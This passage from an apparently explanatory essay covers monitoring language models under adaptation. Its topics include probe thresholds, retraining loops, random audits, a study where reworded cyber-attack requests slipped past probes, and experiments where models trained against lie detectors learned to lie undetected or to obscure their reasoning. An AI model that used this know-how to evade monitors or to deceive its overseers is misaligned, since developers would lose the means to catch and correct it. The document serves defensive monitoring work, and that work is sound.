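The solution is simple when the cost of a change is the value assigned to the new input minus the value assigned to the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. The first player should find the threshold that would work best if nobody cheated, then make it stricter by exactly the largest cost people will accept to pass. Deserving people who fall short of the stricter threshold have to change their inputs, at a cost, to reach it, while those already beyond it don't. The cost of reaching it is more than anybody else will accept.

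In the running example, suppose anyone the probe would flag is willing to rewrite a request if this lowers its score by enough, up to a limit of 1 point. The results per 100,000 outputs depend on who does the rewriting:

| Threshold | Who rewrites | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | Nobody | 37 | 989 |
| 2.33 | Only harmful users | 9 | 989 |
| 1.33 | Only harmful users | 37 | about 9,170 |
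| 1.33 | Everybody | 37 | 989 |

The stricter threshold restores the original result only if safe users also rewrite their requests. Similar adaptation by all applicants is plausible in school admissions, where every family wants a place and can learn the rule. But someone with an innocent question about network security probably doesn't know the probe exists, so a language model's traffic is likely to resemble the third row.

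If only harmful users adapt, the cost rule can favour a higher threshold. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. Before the adaptation, the best threshold was 2.15, with a total cost of 7,170. After the adaptation, the total at that threshold is about 10,320, which is more than the 10,000 with no probe. The best threshold is now 2.80, where the total is about 9,900. It is higher because lowering the threshold adds as many false alarms as before but usually catches fewer additional harmful outputs. In this example, adaptation lowers the best threshold only if a miss is worse than about 370 false alarms.

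Users who know the exact threshold would lower their scores to just below it. At a threshold of 2.33, about 28 of the 100 harmful outputs would bunch just under it. Roughly one output in ten between 2.23 and 2.33 would be harmful, compared with fewer than one in a hundred above the threshold. Reading a sample from that band would quickly reveal the harmful outputs. Users who are unsure of the threshold would leave a wider margin, which would make the bunching harder to see.

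An operator might try to keep the threshold secret, but Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy unreliable because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. Outsiders learn something each time a probe blocks a request, and much less if the probe only sends alarms to reviewers.

The theory also needs a realistic model of what an attacker loses, in effort or effectiveness, by changing a score. Spam is a favourable case, because a spammer who removes the link to a malicious site defeats the purpose of the message. On reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a classifier designed to withstand gaming beat a standard one when spammers gamed even a little, although the gaming was simulated and the model of spammers' losses was only roughly right. If these losses can take any form, finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable in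 the worst case, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to local optima, under standard assumptions. It is still easy to search for the best single threshold on one score, but it is hard for an operator to know what an attacker loses by rewriting.

### Retraining against a moving target

Operators usually respond to adaptation by collecting new data and resetting the monitor, which may prompt the system to adapt again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this loop for any prediction that changes what it predicts. For example, if a bank expects an applicant to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case.

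"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two goals. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it produces. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Attackers rewrite their requests only if the probe would otherwise flag more than a third of them, and rewriting lowers the requests' mean score from 2 to 1. Each month, the operator chooses the threshold that would have given the lowest total loss on last month's traffic, again counting a miss as 100 false alarms.

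| Month | Threshold | Plain attacks the probe would flag | Do attackers rewrite? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 44% | Yes | 10,320 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 21% | No | 8,140 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 44% | Yes | 10,320 |

The cycle never ends, because no threshold is stable. Yet a threshold of 2.44, just high enough that attackers gain too little from rewriting to bother, would cost about 7,430 every month. An operator can get that result only by anticipating the attackers' response and keeping the threshold at 2.44 even when 2.15 looks better on the latest data.

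Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is how quickly its slope can change. The invented case does not meet this condition because a tiny move across the critical threshold changes every attacker's behaviour at once. Real attackers differ in how much effort they will make, so their combined response should be smoother, but that does not guarantee convergence. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist when predictions strongly influence the data, or may be too hard to compute.

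Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. In the simplest version, the expected outcome is α times a stable signal that the model cannot influence, plus β times the model's current prediction. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) With a penalty δ on large predictions, each round of retraining gives

new prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

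The process converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. If β is 3 and there is no penalty, the distance from the fixed point triples in each round. With a penalty of 6, the distance shrinks to three-sevenths of its previous value in each round. The penalty also shrinks the final predictions, but they rank cases in the same order as the stable signal, so an operator could recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

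For a monitor, the stable signal would be whatever a harmful user can't remove from a request without losing the help they want. Hardt assumes that such a signal exists but does not show how much of it a particular probe measures. Attackers who search for a probe's weak points may also respond in ways the equation does not describe.

Statistical guarantees do not solve this problem. Gao notes that the high-confidence bound on false alarms does not cover an adaptive sequence of redeployments.

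### Random audits and inspection games

Attackers are safe from a fixed threshold as long as they score below it. Random audits below the threshold remove that safety. The theory of inspection games, which analysts have applied to arms control and tax enforcement, shows how much auditing it takes to deter a violation.

Suppose a user gains G from a harmful request that goes undetected and loses L if an auditor catches it. With an audit probability of q, the request is worth making only if (1 − q) × G exceeds q × L. Auditing therefore deters the user when

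q > G / (G + L)

If losing an account hurts a user 50 times as much as one successful request helps, an audit rate of just over 2% is enough to deter them. But if the audits deter everyone, reviewers find nothing, and the operator will be tempted to stop auditing. Users who expect this will offend again. Without a commitment, in equilibrium the operator audits some of the time and users offend some of the time. An operator who can credibly commit to a fixed audit rate does better.

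A low audit rate is more likely to catch users who make repeated harmful requests. A user who makes 100 harmful requests has a 63% chance of being audited at least once if the audit rate is 1%, and a 10% chance if it is 0.1%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises harm when reading it and can connect the requests to one person. If users can open new accounts freely, L is small and deterrence largely disappears.

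Deterrence does not carry over directly to a language model, which has no account to lose. An audit changes the model's behaviour only if developers use the result in training. Once a model has adapted to its monitor, audits are useful mainly for finding cases the monitor missed.

### How much rewriting helps users in practice

Rewriting a request can take little effort. In the Gemini study, which used the same weighted threshold for every kind of attack, a language model reworded plain requests for help with cyber-attacks to make them less obvious. An automatic check confirmed that the rewritten requests still produced harmful answers. The table compares several monitors, with false-alarm rates for ordinary short prompts.

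| Monitor | False-alarm rate | Plain attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Similar attention probe, different pooling | 0.5% | 8.1% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 1.0% | 11.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 33.9% |

When attacks are rewritten, the likelihood ratio of an alarm from the selected probe falls from about 131 to 82, so an alarm is still strong evidence of an attack. The absence of an alarm weakens far more as evidence against an attack, reducing the odds by a factor of only 2.3, compared with nearly 12 before.

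The linear probe was the least affected, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The language models also missed many more rewritten attacks than plain ones, so the second stage of a cascade can have the same weakness.

It is unclear how closely the rewriting was adapted to the probe. Kramár and colleagues describe a single attempt per attack, without feedback, but also report using an automated search to optimise the rewriting instructions. The 42.5% therefore represents an attack somewhere between a casual user's and the most determined attacker's. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

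Testing a probe only on a stored collection of known jailbreaks can make it seem much harder to evade than it is. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks, compared with 8.6% of plain attacks.

### Training with a detector in the loop

Training can exert more pressure than users do, because a developer may reward a model over many thousands of attempts. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested one way of using a detector during training, in which labellers compare a truthful answer with a deceptive one. A probe on the model's activations flags possible lies. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller who recognises deception, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who tends to prefer the lie.

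The labellers were simulated. A truthful answer had a value of 1, a lie that the probe caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. If a model lied without regard to the probe, its average reward for a lie at sensitivity s would be

2 × (1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

Telling the truth would then have a higher expected reward once sensitivity exceeded one-third. But a model that tries many answers can find the kinds of lies the probe misses, and each of those lies still gets a reward of 2. Telling those lies therefore maximizes reward, even if the probe misses only a few kinds.

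In the experiments, some models trained with rewards on answers they generated themselves lied more than 85% of the time and evaded the probe. The same method produced honest models if the probe's sensitivity was high enough, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on fixed pairs of answers, which allows less exploration, kept deception below 25% at realistic probe sensitivities.

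A developer's choice of threshold can therefore influence what kind of model training produces. In this study, raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 0% to 25% increased the probe's sensitivity from about 35% to 99.8%. A low false-alarm rate saves expensive labellers' time, but the probe then misses more lies, which the model can learn to tell during training.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with larger models. At a sensitivity of 99%, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still much higher than the 1% expected if a model lied in every answer and its lies resembled those used to set the threshold. Some of the difference may be judging error, because the language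 model used to judge honesty had agreed with people in only 91% of cases in the earlier study.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that the false-alarm rate could become too high to be useful when the detector's training data differed from the data used to train the model. The high sensitivity that favours honesty may therefore be impractical outside the domain where developers built the detector.

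They used the probe only to label answers, not as a direct penalty during reinforcement learning. According to their summary of other work, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat led it to obscure its reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem when they used deception probes to penalise a model directly, but they could prevent it by keeping the model close enough to its original version or by weighting the penalty appropriately. Training against a monitor does not always cause evasion, but nobody can tell from the monitor's original error rates whether it will.

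### Validating with a detector instead of training on it

A developer can also keep the detector out of training and use it only to reject finished models. The difference can be large. Suppose one candidate model in five is honest, and a test passes 95% of honest models and 10% of deceptive ones. For a randomly chosen model that passes,

chance that it is honest = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 70%

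Now suppose the developer trains every model until it passes, and this teaches deceptive models to pass the test without making them honest. Every model passes, so passing carries no information, and the chance that a model is honest is still 20%. This is the worst case, since training may also make some models honest, as it did in the lie-detector experiments.

Rejecting a failed model and training a new one independently does not weaken the test. The first model to pass has a 70% chance of being honest, whether it was the first candidate or the tenth. This figure assumes that the developer knows one candidate in five is honest and that the candidates are independent. Real attempts share data, methods and mistakes, so repeated failures are evidence against all the candidates, including the one that passes.

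Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 40% of its models are honest or that none are. The average is still 20%, and if the first model passes, it has a 70% chance of being honest. If five models fail before one passes, the one that passes has only a 25% chance of being honest, because the failures make it more likely that the developer's methods never produce honest models.

Testing many versions of one model is worse. If each version of a deceptive model had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 versions would pass 88% of the time. A developer who released any version that passed would learn almost nothing from the pass, and the chance that the released model was honest would be about 22%. Results for versions of one model are usually correlated, which reduces the effect.

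Developers who adjust their training after each failed test are also optimising against the detector by hand, though much more slowly than an algorithm would. If these adjustments raised the pass rate of deceptive models from 10% to 50%, a model that passed would have only a 32% chance of being honest. Validation is safer than training on the detector mainly because it optimises against the detector less strongly.

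### Operating a monitor under adaptation

A developer with several monitors should keep at least one out of training, which includes not using it to label training data, and should record how often its results influence a decision. The reserved monitor should work differently from the others, because two probes trained on the same examples may well miss the same outputs, and a model that has learned to evade one could then evade both. Reviewers can read a sample of the outputs that only the reserved monitor flags. If they confirm more of these flags than before, the model may be evading the other monitors.

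The positives used for testing need regular replacement, and confirmed alarms are a poor source of new ones. In the running example, harmful outputs above the threshold of 2.33 score 3.02 on average. If the mean for all harmful outputs falls from 2 to 1, the average for those the probe still catches falls only to 2.79. A team that collected new examples only from its alarms would hardly notice the change. The team also needs attacks from testers who are trying to evade the current monitor, and harmful outputs that audits find below the threshold.

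The threshold should allow for the largest shift the operator considers plausible. These are the total costs per 100,000 outputs when a miss is worth 100 false alarms:

| Threshold | If harmful outputs keep a mean of 2 | If their mean falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 7,170 | 10,320 |
| 2.36 | 7,320 | 10,040 |
| 2.80 | 8,140 | 9,900 |
| No probe | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A threshold of 2.80 has the lowest cost in the worst case, but costs nearly 1,000 more than the best choice if nobody adapts. A threshold of 2.36 is a reasonable compromise because it costs only about 150 more than the best choice whether or not anyone adapts. An operator who must keep the false-alarm rate at 1% would leave the threshold at 2.33, but should plan for sensitivity to be 37% without adaptation and 9% with it.

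A second monitor allows a lower threshold and a larger margin. At the cascade's threshold of 1.60, the same shift reduces the probe's sensitivity from 66% to 27%, but the probe still sends the second monitor about three times as many harmful outputs as the stricter threshold would catch. Sending them helps only if the second monitor recognises the adapted outputs.

Finally, reviewers should randomly audit some of the outputs the probe did not flag. If a team can read about 1,000 of 100,000 outputs a day, using 200 of those readings for random audits reduces the probe's expected catch from 37 harmful outputs a day to about 34. The audits would find about four harmful outputs a month before the system adapts and five or six after. Those numbers are too small to measure the probe's sensitivity, but even one confirmed miss can reveal a kind of attack that the team's tests did not include.
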